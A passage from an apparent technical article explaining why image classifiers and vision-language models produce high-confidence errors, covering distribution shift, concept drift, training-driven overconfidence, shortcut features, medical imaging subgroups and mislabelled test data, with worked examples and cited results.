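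The limit applies to the share of errors that are confident, so the number of confident errors can still grow. In the foggy-camera example, confident errors tripled, but 2,000 of the 2,480 errors had confidence of 0.95 or below. Ordinary covariate shift may therefore explain a higher number of confident errors than expected, but it is a less likely explanation if most of the errors are confident.

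It is less clear how far an AUROC of 0.85 generalises. The average comes almost entirely from artificially damaged images, and the networks did somewhat worse on the real photographs of ObjectNet. Noise was also more harmful to two networks that Shin and Kim tested on CIFAR-100. AUROC fell from 0.88 on ordinary pictures to 0.71 on noisy ones for an 18-layer network, and from 0.89 to 0.67 for a wider network. At 0.67, the limit on $q$ is 66%, so noise alone could cause up to about two thirds of the errors to score above the median correct output.

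### Photographs selected for failure

On ImageNet-A, every network's confidence is poor at ranking right answers above errors. The AUROC of ResNet-50 is 0.55, so its confidence barely separates the two. Larger models do somewhat better, with 0.66 for a small vision transformer and 0.72 for a large one, but the large one achieves a far higher AUROC on damaged pictures.

ImageNet-A counts as covariate shift because its photographs are unaltered and the right labels are still on the network's list. It differs from other covariate shift in that it keeps only pictures that a classifier got wrong. This selection removes the ordinary pictures, on which high confidence goes with a right answer. Many of the remaining pictures have a feature that strongly suggests the wrong class, and other classifiers may respond to the same feature.

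Operators can make such a selection unintentionally. A folder of customer complaints contains only pictures that the system got wrong, and if people review all outputs below the acceptance threshold, every complaint concerns a confident error. The errors then cluster at the top of the confidence range because of how the folder was filled. Ranking figures from random samples, like most of those in the table, are the wrong standard for judging such a folder.

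### Pictures that no longer show the answer

Confidence can also stay high after a picture has lost all the information needed to answer correctly. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, studied this with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes and halved the visibility step by step from 250 metres to just under 2 metres. At each step they put a red box around one object and asked the model which of four listed things it was, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25. They measured confidence as the largest of the model's four option probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, so the set-up resembles a classifier with four classes.

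Accuracy stayed near its original level until visibility dropped below about 60 metres, then fell sharply. For Qwen3-VL-2B it was 0.97 at 62.5 metres, 0.74 at 15.6, 0.38 at 7.8 and 0.25 at 3.9. The table shows how confidence had changed in the thickest fog, with a blank grey picture for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, thickest fog | Mean confidence, thickest fog | Mean confidence, blank picture |
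|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Four of the five models had a mean confidence between 0.68 and 0.84 when their accuracy was little better than chance. The exception, SmolVLM2, was underconfident even in light fog, with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.86 at 62.5 metres. In thick fog, each model's confidence was almost the same as on a blank picture, so confidence seems to settle at that level once the object has disappeared. A calibrated model's confidence would settle at about 0.25.

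Confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones in moderate fog but failed to in thick fog. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at just under 2 metres. Fauzan and Surya pooled the answers at visibilities of 15.6 metres or less with answers on simulated murky-water images. Qwen3-VL-2B gave 4,112 of these answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 45% were right. If those scores had been calibrated, at most 411 answers would have been wrong, but about 2,260 were, which is at least 5.5 times as many. The ratio was also at least 5 for InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B.

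Their results also show that fog can produce errors that look like a specific fault. In another test, the researchers named an object and asked whether it was the one in the box. The name was right half the time. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B answered "No" to almost every question, with a mean confidence between 0.92 and 1.00. When the right answer was "Yes", they were nearly always wrong. A reviewer who saw only those answers would find confident errors all of the same kind and might suspect a faulty class or a planted rule.

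When the list of four things included the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four confident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the pictures at 7.8 metres. The models' outputs can therefore reflect the loss of visibility even though their confidence does not. However, the same models almost never chose this option in the yes-or-no test, and an ordinary classifier does not have it.

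The models are small (2 to 5 billion parameters) and simulated fog differs from real fog, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. But the study is a reason to be careful with the average over 77 shifts. According to Fauzan and Surya, the five strengths of fog in ImageNet-C correspond to visibilities of about 55 to 110 metres, and none of them changed any model's accuracy by more than 5 points. Choosing among 1,000 classes is harder than choosing among four, so the same fog probably lowers an ImageNet classifier's accuracy more. Still, even the benchmark's thickest fog is much thinner than the fog in which ranking broke down in this study, and a camera on a mountainside may encounter fog that thick.

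### Label shift

In label shift each class looks as it did before. A fixed model therefore gives zebras the same spread of scores as ever and makes the same share of errors on them, and only the number of zebras changes. For a confidence threshold $\tau$,

$$P_d(\text{wrong},\, \hat{p} > \tau) = \sum_k P_d(Y = k)\; P_t(\text{wrong},\, \hat{p} > \tau \mid Y = k)$$

Confident errors become more common if the classes that the model confidently misclassifies become more frequent. Gogulapati's network, for example, misclassified 16.3% of cats and 2.9% of automobiles. Its error rate would be 9.6% on a stream with equal numbers of each and 15% on one where nine pictures in ten were cats, although it would be no worse at recognising either.

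Ackerman and colleagues do not count a change in class frequencies as drift, because it would not normally affect accuracy. That is reasonable where the classes are about equally difficult, but even then the errors can move from one output to another. Suppose that zebra and wildebeest were equally common in training and that a calibrated model is equally good at recognising both. Of 2,000 outputs at 0.95 confidence, 1,000 are "zebra" and 1,000 are "wildebeest", and each group contains 50 errors. Then the herds move, and wildebeest make up 90% of the animals. Among the same number of pictures there are now 1.8 times as many wildebeest and a fifth as many zebras:

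| Output at 0.95 confidence | Zebras | Wildebeest | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zebra", before | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| "Zebra", after | 190 | 90 | 32% |
| "Wildebeest", before | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| "Wildebeest", after | 10 | 1,710 | 0.6% |

There are still 100 errors in 2,000 outputs, so the overall observed-to-expected ratio stays at 1. But the 280 "zebra" outputs contain 90 errors, all of them wildebeest, where 14 would be expected from their scores, a ratio of 6.4. Only the number of animals of each species passing the camera has changed, but the model looks as if it has learned a bad rule for zebras. An operator can test for pure label shift by checking the error rate for true wildebeest, which should be the same as in validation.

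### New classes

When a class arrives that is not on the network's list, every output for it is wrong. For a set of such pictures with mean confidence $\bar{p}$, the observed-to-expected ratio is

$$\frac{n}{\sum_q (1 - \hat{p}_q)} = \frac{1}{1 - \bar{p}}$$

The ratio is 2.5 at a mean confidence of 0.6 and 20 at a mean of 0.95. Confidence would have to drop to zero for the scores to predict these errors, but softmax confidence cannot reach zero because the largest of $K$ values that sum to 1 is at least $1/K$. The number of high-confidence errors depends on how far the scores fall.

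Ackerman and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with one class left out, then added pictures of the missing class to the test data. They report that the networks often gave these pictures a wrong label with high confidence, but they do not say how often. They suggest that a model has a default class, which it outputs when no other class fits. If that class was common in training, its frequency could raise the model's confidence. They also suggest that most pictures of the new class may lie well inside the region that the network assigns to an old one. Their experiments do not directly support either explanation.

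Their own comparisons of confidence scores suggest that the effect varies a good deal. On MNIST, a convolutional network's scores changed detectably once a digit left out of training made up 1% or 2% of the data. The new digits as a group must therefore have had clearly different scores from the familiar ones, and probably lower ones, since a network with 99% accuracy leaves little room for higher scores. On CIFAR-10, the new class had to make up at least 6% of the data, and the test never detected cars for the network trained without them. That network seems to have given cars scores similar to those for the classes it was trained on.

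Images unrelated to the task do not reliably lower confidence either. Ovadia and colleagues ran their digit networks on NotMNIST, a set of pictures of letters, and most methods gave high-confidence outputs. Ackerman and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained without zeros. Pictures of random pixels had to make up 21% of the data before the confidence scores changed detectably, compared with 1% for pictures of zeros. A camera with a broken sensor could therefore send noise for some time without changing the scores much.

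None of the 77 ImageNet shifts includes a new class, so the ranking figures from Shin and Kim do not apply to new classes. A new class can produce confident errors that all involve one kind of animal and recur whenever it appears. An operator would naturally call this a systematic failure, and the cause would be a change in what the camera photographs.

### Concept drift

Under pure concept drift the confidence scores cannot change at all. A fixed model computes its confidence $g(x)$ from the picture $x$ and nothing else. The share of outputs with confidence at or below any level $t$ is therefore a property of the pictures alone. If the distribution of pictures is the same in training and deployment, so is this share:

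$$P_t(X) = P_d(X) \;\Rightarrow\; P_t\bigl(g(X) \le t\bigr) = P_d\bigl(g(X) \le t\bigr) \quad \text{for every } t$$

The right labels do not appear in this equation. They matter only for the number of errors. If $f(x)$ is the class that the model outputs, the rate of confident errors in deployment is

$$P_d(\text{wrong},\, g(X) > \tau) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{g(X) > \tau\}\,\bigl(1 - P_d(Y = f(X) \mid X)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

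where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Concept drift leaves that factor alone and changes the one after it, which can take any value from 0 to 1. In principle every confident output could become wrong overnight while the histogram of confidence stayed exactly the same.

The feral dogs from the first section show this on a smaller scale. Suppose the weather is clear, the camera photographs the same animals as before, and 500 of the classifier's 8,000 confident outputs correctly label feral dogs as "wild carnivore". The project then reclassifies feral dogs as domestic animals. The next 10,000 pictures again produce 500 such outputs, all of which are now errors. Confident errors rise from 160 to 660, but the number expected from the scores is still 160.

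Fog also tripled the confident errors from this camera, but they remained about a fifth of all errors. Under concept drift, the 600 lower-confidence errors don't change, so the confident share rises from 21% to 52%. The new errors have high scores because they are outputs that used to be correct, and correct outputs mostly have high scores. Concept drift can therefore concentrate errors at the top of the confidence range, which covariate shift usually does not, without any flaw in how the model learned its original task.

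When a class definition changes, the images often change too, and the change in images may shift the confidence histogram. But an operator cannot tell from an unchanged histogram whether the definitions have changed. Even labelled samples will miss the problem if the reviewers still follow the old rule, because their labels will agree with the model's outdated outputs.

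## How a network comes to be certain and wrong

Shift can explain why a network starts to make more errors, but not why some of those errors score near 1. The training loss favours extreme scores, and some networks also produce them on inputs far from the training data. If the training pictures lack some kind of animal, a rule that worked on the others can misclassify it with the usual confidence. In some newer systems, almost every output scores close to 1, whatever the picture.

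### Training keeps widening the gap

Engineers train most classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, which is another name for negative log-likelihood. For one picture it equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. With two classes, this probability depends only on the gap $d$ by which the true class's logit exceeds the other one:

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log(1 + e^{-d})$$

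Suppose a network labels a zebra correctly with a gap of 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. The label is already correct, but widening the gap still lowers the loss. The last column gives the loss when a gap of the same size favours the wrong class.

| Size of the gap | Confidence | Loss if the output is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
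| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 |

The loss on a correct output approaches zero without reaching it. Its slope is $-(1 - p_y)$, so training pushes less strongly to widen the gap as confidence rises, but it does not stop pushing. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) notes that, for any number of classes, training keeps moving the probabilities toward 0 and 1 even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

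Misclassified training pictures work against this pressure. Doubling every gap from 2 to 4 lowers the loss by 0.109 on each right output and raises it by 1.891 on each wrong one, so the average loss falls as long as fewer than about 5.4% of outputs are wrong. If a network gets 1% of its training pictures and 10% of new pictures wrong, doubling the gaps would therefore lower its training loss but raise its loss on new pictures.

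Şimşek, Hall and Sagun recorded this pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022). After 10 passes through the training images, their networks correctly classified 98% of the training images and 82% of the test images. After 100 passes, the figures were 100% and 83%. The loss on test images had started to rise around the fifth pass. Confidence kept increasing after the tenth, which the researchers attribute to growing weights.

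The growth extends beyond pictures that the network gets right. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) treats a picture's logits as a vector with a length and a direction. A longer vector in the same direction gives the same output with higher confidence. Training with cross-entropy lengthened the vector both for familiar kinds of picture and for pictures unrelated to the task. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) traces the growth to the last layer. Focal loss gives a picture less influence on training once the network is confident in the right class. At first, networks trained with cross-entropy had smaller last-layer weights than those trained with focal loss, but their weights became larger somewhere between the 150th and 250th pass.

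The overconfident networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 fit this account. On CIFAR-100, an old five-layer network's mean confidence was close to its accuracy, unlike the 110-layer network's. Calibration got worse with more layers, more filters per layer and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, so the network became both more accurate and more overconfident. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the causes.

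Networks designed since then show that cross-entropy does not always lead to overconfidence. Hekler and colleagues found that the recent models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet. These models had extensive pretraining and stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, but comparing finished models cannot show what caused the underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs for the same classes, their expected calibration error was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original test pictures, while that of older models was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

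Correcting underconfidence can cause confident errors. Temperature scaling raises an underconfident model's scores, which may then be too high when picture quality drops. This probably explains why Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased EVA's calibration error by 0.034 on the most heavily damaged pictures. An operator who finds more confident errors than expected should therefore check whether someone has rescaled the scores, and which pictures they used to do it.

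### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a large family of ReLU networks reaches confidence arbitrarily close to 1 on inputs far enough from the training data. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

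The proof takes an input $x$ and multiplies all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$.

1. The scaled input $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points, so the input cannot leave a region and later return to it. As there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
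2. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the weights for the class and $a_k$ is the constant. The gap between the leading class $k^*$ and another class $l$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l) \cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_l)$$

3. For almost every $x$, a single class has the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$. Its gap over every other class then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax value tends to 1.

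With two classes and a gap of $0.7\alpha + 0.3$, for example, confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.978 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.9993 at $\alpha = 10$. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the region, and identical weights are hard to imagine in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling cannot prevent the effect, because dividing a growing gap by a constant only slows its growth.

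In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with the input's distance from the training examples. For an input far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

Real pictures cannot go arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images, and they tested images within the permitted range. They scaled up pictures of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified them with 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then moved the pixel values back into the permitted range, and the network still had confidence above 95% on 99.9% of the pictures. These pictures are unusual, however, because a factor of 8.1 leaves about 88% of the values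 at the maximum.

Confidence was lower on noise that had not been scaled up. The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on several kinds of picture. The last column is for a network that Hein and colleagues also trained to give all classes equal probability on noise, including noise they had altered to raise the network's confidence.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise added |
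|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The ordinary network had higher confidence on noise than on photographs of classrooms, so its confidence did not drop steadily as pictures became less like the training data. Training with noise corrected the scores for noise and improved those for house numbers. It made no difference for everyday objects and classrooms, which look more like CIFAR-10 pictures and are closer to what a deployed camera might photograph.

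The theorem doesn't cover most of the errors that concern an operator. A photo of a zebra in fog has ordinary pixel values and is close to other zebra pictures, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a high score for it. The theorem also doesn't cover vision transformers, whose attention layers are not linear within regions. It is still a good reason not to read softmax confidence as a measure of how familiar an input is.

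### The white dog

Many confident errors on normal photographs come from gaps in the training set. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, a network labels a white dog "cat" because it learned from black dogs and light-coloured cats.

A toy network with two features is enough to reproduce this. Let colour $c$ be +1 for a light coat and −1 for a dark one, and let shape $s$ be +1 for a cat's face and −1 for a dog's. The logit gap in favour of "cat" is

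$$d = w_c\, c + w_s\, s$$

where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the weights that training chooses. Every training cat has $c = s = +1$ and every training dog has $c = s = -1$, so the loss depends only on the sum $w_c + w_s$. A white dog has $c = +1$ and $s = -1$, which makes the gap $w_c - w_s$. The networks in this table all have weights that add up to 4:

| Colour weight | Shape weight | Training pictures | White dog |
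|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | All right at 0.98 | "Cat" at 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | All right at 0.98 | "Cat" at 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | All right at 0.98 | Tie at 0.50 |
| 0 | 4 | All right at 0.98 | "Dog" at 0.98 |

Testing on the training pictures cannot tell these networks apart, and neither can testing on held-out pictures from the same collection. Which of these networks training produces depends on how easily the network learns each feature. Şimşek and colleagues describe simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Coat colour is simpler than the shape of a nose, and once colour separates the classes, little loss remains to make the network learn nose shape.

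Longer training then increases the network's confidence in the error. If the weights double from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, the network assigns the same labels, but its confidence that the white dog is a cat rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

Coat colour here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. An attacker can also plant a shortcut, as a trigger. The missing white dogs are a case of covariate shift, which does not require any change over time. If white dogs were always common where the camera stands, the errors begin on the first day and continue at a steady rate.

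Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that high-confidence errors share visible features that the network could have used, such as whiskers. Without this assumption, no search method could do better than picking pictures at random.

### Shortcuts that were accurate in training

Relying on a shortcut can be reasonable at the time of training. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, compare this to a doctor considering how common a disease is among patients like the one being tested. A feature that does not define the class can still help identify it when the rest of the image is ambiguous.

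Suppose that 90% of the light-coloured animals in the training set are cats, and a blurred picture shows a light-coloured animal whose shape is twice as likely for a dog as for a cat. Colour gives odds of 9 to 1 for a cat and shape gives 2 to 1 for a dog, so the combined odds are 4.5 to 1 for a cat, a probability of 0.82. A well-calibrated network should give that score. If the camera then moves to a town where half of the light-coloured animals are dogs, the correct probability of a cat drops to 0.33, but the network still gives 0.82.

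Sun and colleagues define this as a change in the joint distribution of the class $y$ and a nuisance factor $z$, such as coat colour, while the appearance of each combination stays the same:

$$P_t(y, z) \neq P_d(y, z), \qquad P_t(x \mid y, z) = P_d(x \mid y, z)$$

In general this is not covariate shift, because the chance that a given picture shows a cat has changed, nor is it label shift in the usual sense, because the typical appearance of a dog has also changed, with more dogs now light-coloured. It does count as label shift if each combination of class and colour is treated as its own class.

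Experiments on coloured handwritten digits and chest X-rays varied how strongly the nuisance factor was associated with the class. An ordinary network's performance declined smoothly as the association moved away from its training value. A confident error of this kind therefore involves both a fault, because the network relies on the nuisance factor, and drift, because that factor has become less reliable.

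### Features tied to one class or to several

Şimşek and colleagues distinguish two kinds of misleading feature, which they call spurious correlations. A class-specific one is associated with a single wrong class. In CIFAR-10, a sea background is associated with ships, so a network may classify a plane photographed over the sea as a ship. A weak one is associated with several classes. Many cars, ships, birds and deer in the training set have a white background, so a white background favours each of these classes only slightly.

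The two kinds should have different effects on an ensemble. If every network labels the plane over the sea "ship", averaging cannot help. For a plane against white, some networks might output "car", others "ship" and others "deer", and the averaged confidence would be much lower. Şimşek and colleagues hypothesize that ensembles help with the weak kind.

They gave each picture a confusion score. They averaged the class probabilities from several networks, measured how widely the result was spread over the classes, and averaged that measure over all of training. Pictures with high scores accounted for most of the accuracy lost on three newer test sets for the same ten classes. These pictures often had an unusual colour or background, or lacked the features that identify the object, such as the wings of a plane. The researchers found class-specific correlations and wrongly labelled pictures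 among the errors with low scores.

Their results are consistent with the hypothesis but test it only weakly. A low confusion score means that the networks agreed, so averaging could not, by definition, reduce the confidence of an error with a low score. Still, the results suggest that networks disagree on most errors under shift, and that a wrong output shared by many separately trained networks is worth investigating, since either a shortcut or a wrong label could explain it.

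### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

The best-known real cases come from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, starts from the fact that one label often covers several visibly different conditions, as "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours. The researchers looked for performance differences between such subgroups by adding finer labels to the test data, having people look for patterns among the errors, and using an algorithm to find groups. Performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

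Doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain into the chest. The drain is visible on the X-ray, so a network can rely on it instead of on signs of the condition itself. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a 121-layer network on NIH-CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate patients with pneumothorax from those without it, not right outputs from wrong ones. The network did much worse on patients without a drain, who include those still waiting for a diagnosis.

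In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked at confidence in the same collection. They trained simple classifiers on the layer outputs of the image encoder from MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, without changing the encoder's weights. Their test set had 25,596 images, 2,665 of them with pneumothorax. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller difference than in the earlier study.

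The final classifier was overconfident in both groups and slightly better calibrated on images with drains. That difference is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model whose pneumothorax scores are too high everywhere will look less overconfident in the group with the higher rate of pneumothorax, even if it ignores drains. By the study's counts, 13.9% of the test images with drains showed pneumothorax, compared with 7.3% of those without.

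Pedersen and colleagues also tracked the network's confidence from layer to layer. It rose sharply in the last few layers for patients with pneumothorax, which matches earlier experiments where other researchers added red squares to images as an artificial shortcut. But it rose whether or not the patients had drains, so drains cannot be the whole explanation. The drain labels are also doubtful. A computer program produced the labels for all the healthy lungs, and three of the five images that the researchers singled out showed a drain despite being labeled as having none.

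A model can rely on a shortcut without being highly confident. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier tests of six models related to MedCLIP. All six did better on X-rays with drains, which suggests they relied on the drains. Yet three of them, including MedCLIP, gave probabilities clustered around 0.5 when used without further training. An operator who looked for shortcuts only among high-confidence errors would have missed the shortcut in those three models.

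*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) examines confidence within subgroups using conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible classes that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. As with calibration, the overall rate can be good while the rate in a small group is bad, and the paper describes this problem in hospital records. The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately, though the groups that most need this are often the smallest. In the paper's tests, separate calibration often gave much larger sets and results that varied from one data split to another.

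The masking is not always severe. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), the prediction sets contained the right class at a fairly stable rate across patient groups, although their average size varied. These figures have no confidence intervals, so some of the variation may be chance.

Sometimes nobody can calculate confidence by group because the group is not recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospitals usually divide test data by recorded attributes such as age or sex. Unrecorded properties of the image signal can reduce accuracy without showing up in these comparisons.

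### When every answer scores near 1

In some vision-language models, high confidence doesn't distinguish some outputs from others, although all these explanations assume it does. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 2,000 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 benchmark. Erol measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (small units of text) in each answer. Mean confidence was 0.999 and no answer scored below 0.9, but only 55.6% of the answers were right.

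Given the model's scores, the expected number of errors was 2. There were 888, an observed-to-expected ratio of 444. The ratio is this large mostly because the scores are so close to 1. If mean confidence had been 0.998, the expected number would have been 4 and the ratio 222. The model's scores were just as high when it captioned 2,000 other photographs, and 91% of those captions passed, although a caption only had to share one content word with the reference.

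When every output is confident, the confidence of an error is no evidence about its cause. Suppose an operator is trying to decide whether an error comes from a shortcut or from a wrong label in the test set. The fact that the error was confident favours one explanation only if confident errors are more likely under it:

$$\frac{P(\hat{p} > \tau \mid \text{wrong, shortcut})}{P(\hat{p} > \tau \mid \text{wrong, bad label})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

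Both probabilities are 1 for this model at any threshold below its usual score, so the operator learns nothing.

Erol's analysis used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort 100 of the wrong answers by comparing their text with the reference answers. It classed 28 as naming the right object but getting a detail such as its colour wrong, 24 as errors of position or counting, 15 as missing the object, 11 as plausible guesses from the type of scene, and 22 as something else. GPT-4o did not see the photographs, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the errors were clearly of several kinds, and the model that made them had given them all nearly the same confidence.

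The scores may be so uniform partly because of how Erol measured them. Answers to VQAv2 questions are short, and training a model to follow instructions can concentrate nearly all the probability on one token, whether or not the answer is right. The later decimals may still be informative, since an answer scored 0.9999 could be right more often than one scored 0.9990. SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model that Erol ran on the same questions, was also overconfident, but its scores varied widely.

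Changing how confidence is measured can greatly change how many errors look confident. Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, compared seven methods on answers from five models. The table covers five of the methods on questions about financial charts. InternalInspector and BICR are small classifiers, trained on ordinary photographs, that read a model's internal activations. The other three use only the model's outputs.

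| Method | Share of errors scoring above 0.8 | Expected calibration error | AUROC for failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Probing | 93.8% | 0.348 | 0.576 |
| Prompt Ensemble | 56.6% | 0.248 | 0.695 |
| P(True) | 35.4% | 0.285 | 0.650 |
| BICR | 11.6% | 0.149 | 0.590 |
| InternalInspector | 5.9% | 0.043 | 0.621 |

The answers are the same in every row. With Self-Probing, which prompts the model to assess its own answer, nearly all the errors are confident. With InternalInspector hardly any are, although it ranks right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than Self-Probing does. A report that most of a vision-language model's errors are confident therefore means little unless it names the method used to estimate confidence.

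Some of these errors may not depend on the picture at all. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that a vision-language model's answers often barely change when a blank image replaces the picture, because the model can guess from the wording of the question. BICR compares the model's internal activations for the real chart with those for a blanked one. Of the seven methods, only BICR gave lower confidence to answers the model produced without using the chart.

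Vision-language models can avoid near-constant confidence. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested the confidence that models state in words and found most models overconfident, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task. Before interpreting a confident error, an operator can check how often the same model's correct answers have equally high confidence.

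## Faulty labels, faulty pipelines and attacks

A confident error can also have causes other than ordinary learning. The reference label may be wrong and the model right, the software around the network may corrupt its inputs or outputs, or someone may have tampered with the images or the training data. With several of these causes, the model's confidence is as high as it is for correct outputs.

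### When the label is wrong

An operator who compares outputs with labels counts an error whenever the two differ. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives the example of an ImageNet picture of a digital watch labeled "stopwatch". A network that outputs "digital watch" with 0.99 confidence appears to have made a high-confidence error.

Even a low rate of wrong labels has a large effect at the top of the confidence range. Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated, that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at every confidence level, and that wrong outputs never match a wrong label. The apparent error rate at confidence $p$ is then

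$$(1 - p) + \varepsilon p$$

With 3% of labels wrong, this gives:

| Confidence | Real error rate | Apparent error rate | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4.0% | 4 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 31 |

Label errors can make a faultless model look well calibrated at a confidence of 0.80 and badly overconfident at 0.999. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because mislabelled pictures are often ambiguous and get lower scores. Comparing deployment errors with the validation baseline removes the effect if the same people labelled both sets by the same rules. If a project hires less careful reviewers after deployment, apparent errors will rise most noticeably among confident outputs, even though the model hasn't changed.

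### Estimating label errors from confidence

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels with a classifier's own scores. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from the given labels and the class probabilities of a network that did not train on the pictures in question, since a network may memorise wrong labels it has trained on. The method first computes a threshold for each class $j$, which is the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on the pictures $X_j$ with that label:

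$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

It then counts the pictures that have the label $i$ and whose probability for class $j$ reaches $t_j$. A picture that reaches the threshold for several classes counts toward the one with the highest probability. Rescaling the counts to match the number of pictures with each label gives an estimate of how often each true class carries each given label. The estimated rate of label errors is the sum of the entries where the true class and the given label differ.

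Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for dog, 0.90 for cat and 0.60 for fox. A picture labeled "dog" with a fox probability of 0.65 counts as a probable fox. Another picture labeled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.85 does not count as a cat, because the network usually gives cats higher scores than that. A rule that took the most probable class would count both as label errors. Separate thresholds correct for the network being more confident about some classes than others.

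Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is reasonable for leopards, which people mislabel "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but it ignores that a blurred leopard is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. A more serious problem for studying confident errors is that the method cannot distinguish a network's mistake from a wrong label. If a network labels a white dog "cat" at 0.98, confident learning would flag the correct label "dog", just as it would if the picture showed a cat. Someone has to look at the picture to tell whether the label or the network is wrong.

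In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had five online workers look at each flagged picture and choose the given label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. They counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. The table covers the six image collections.

| Test set | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed wrong | Share of flags confirmed | Wrong labels in the whole set |
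|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
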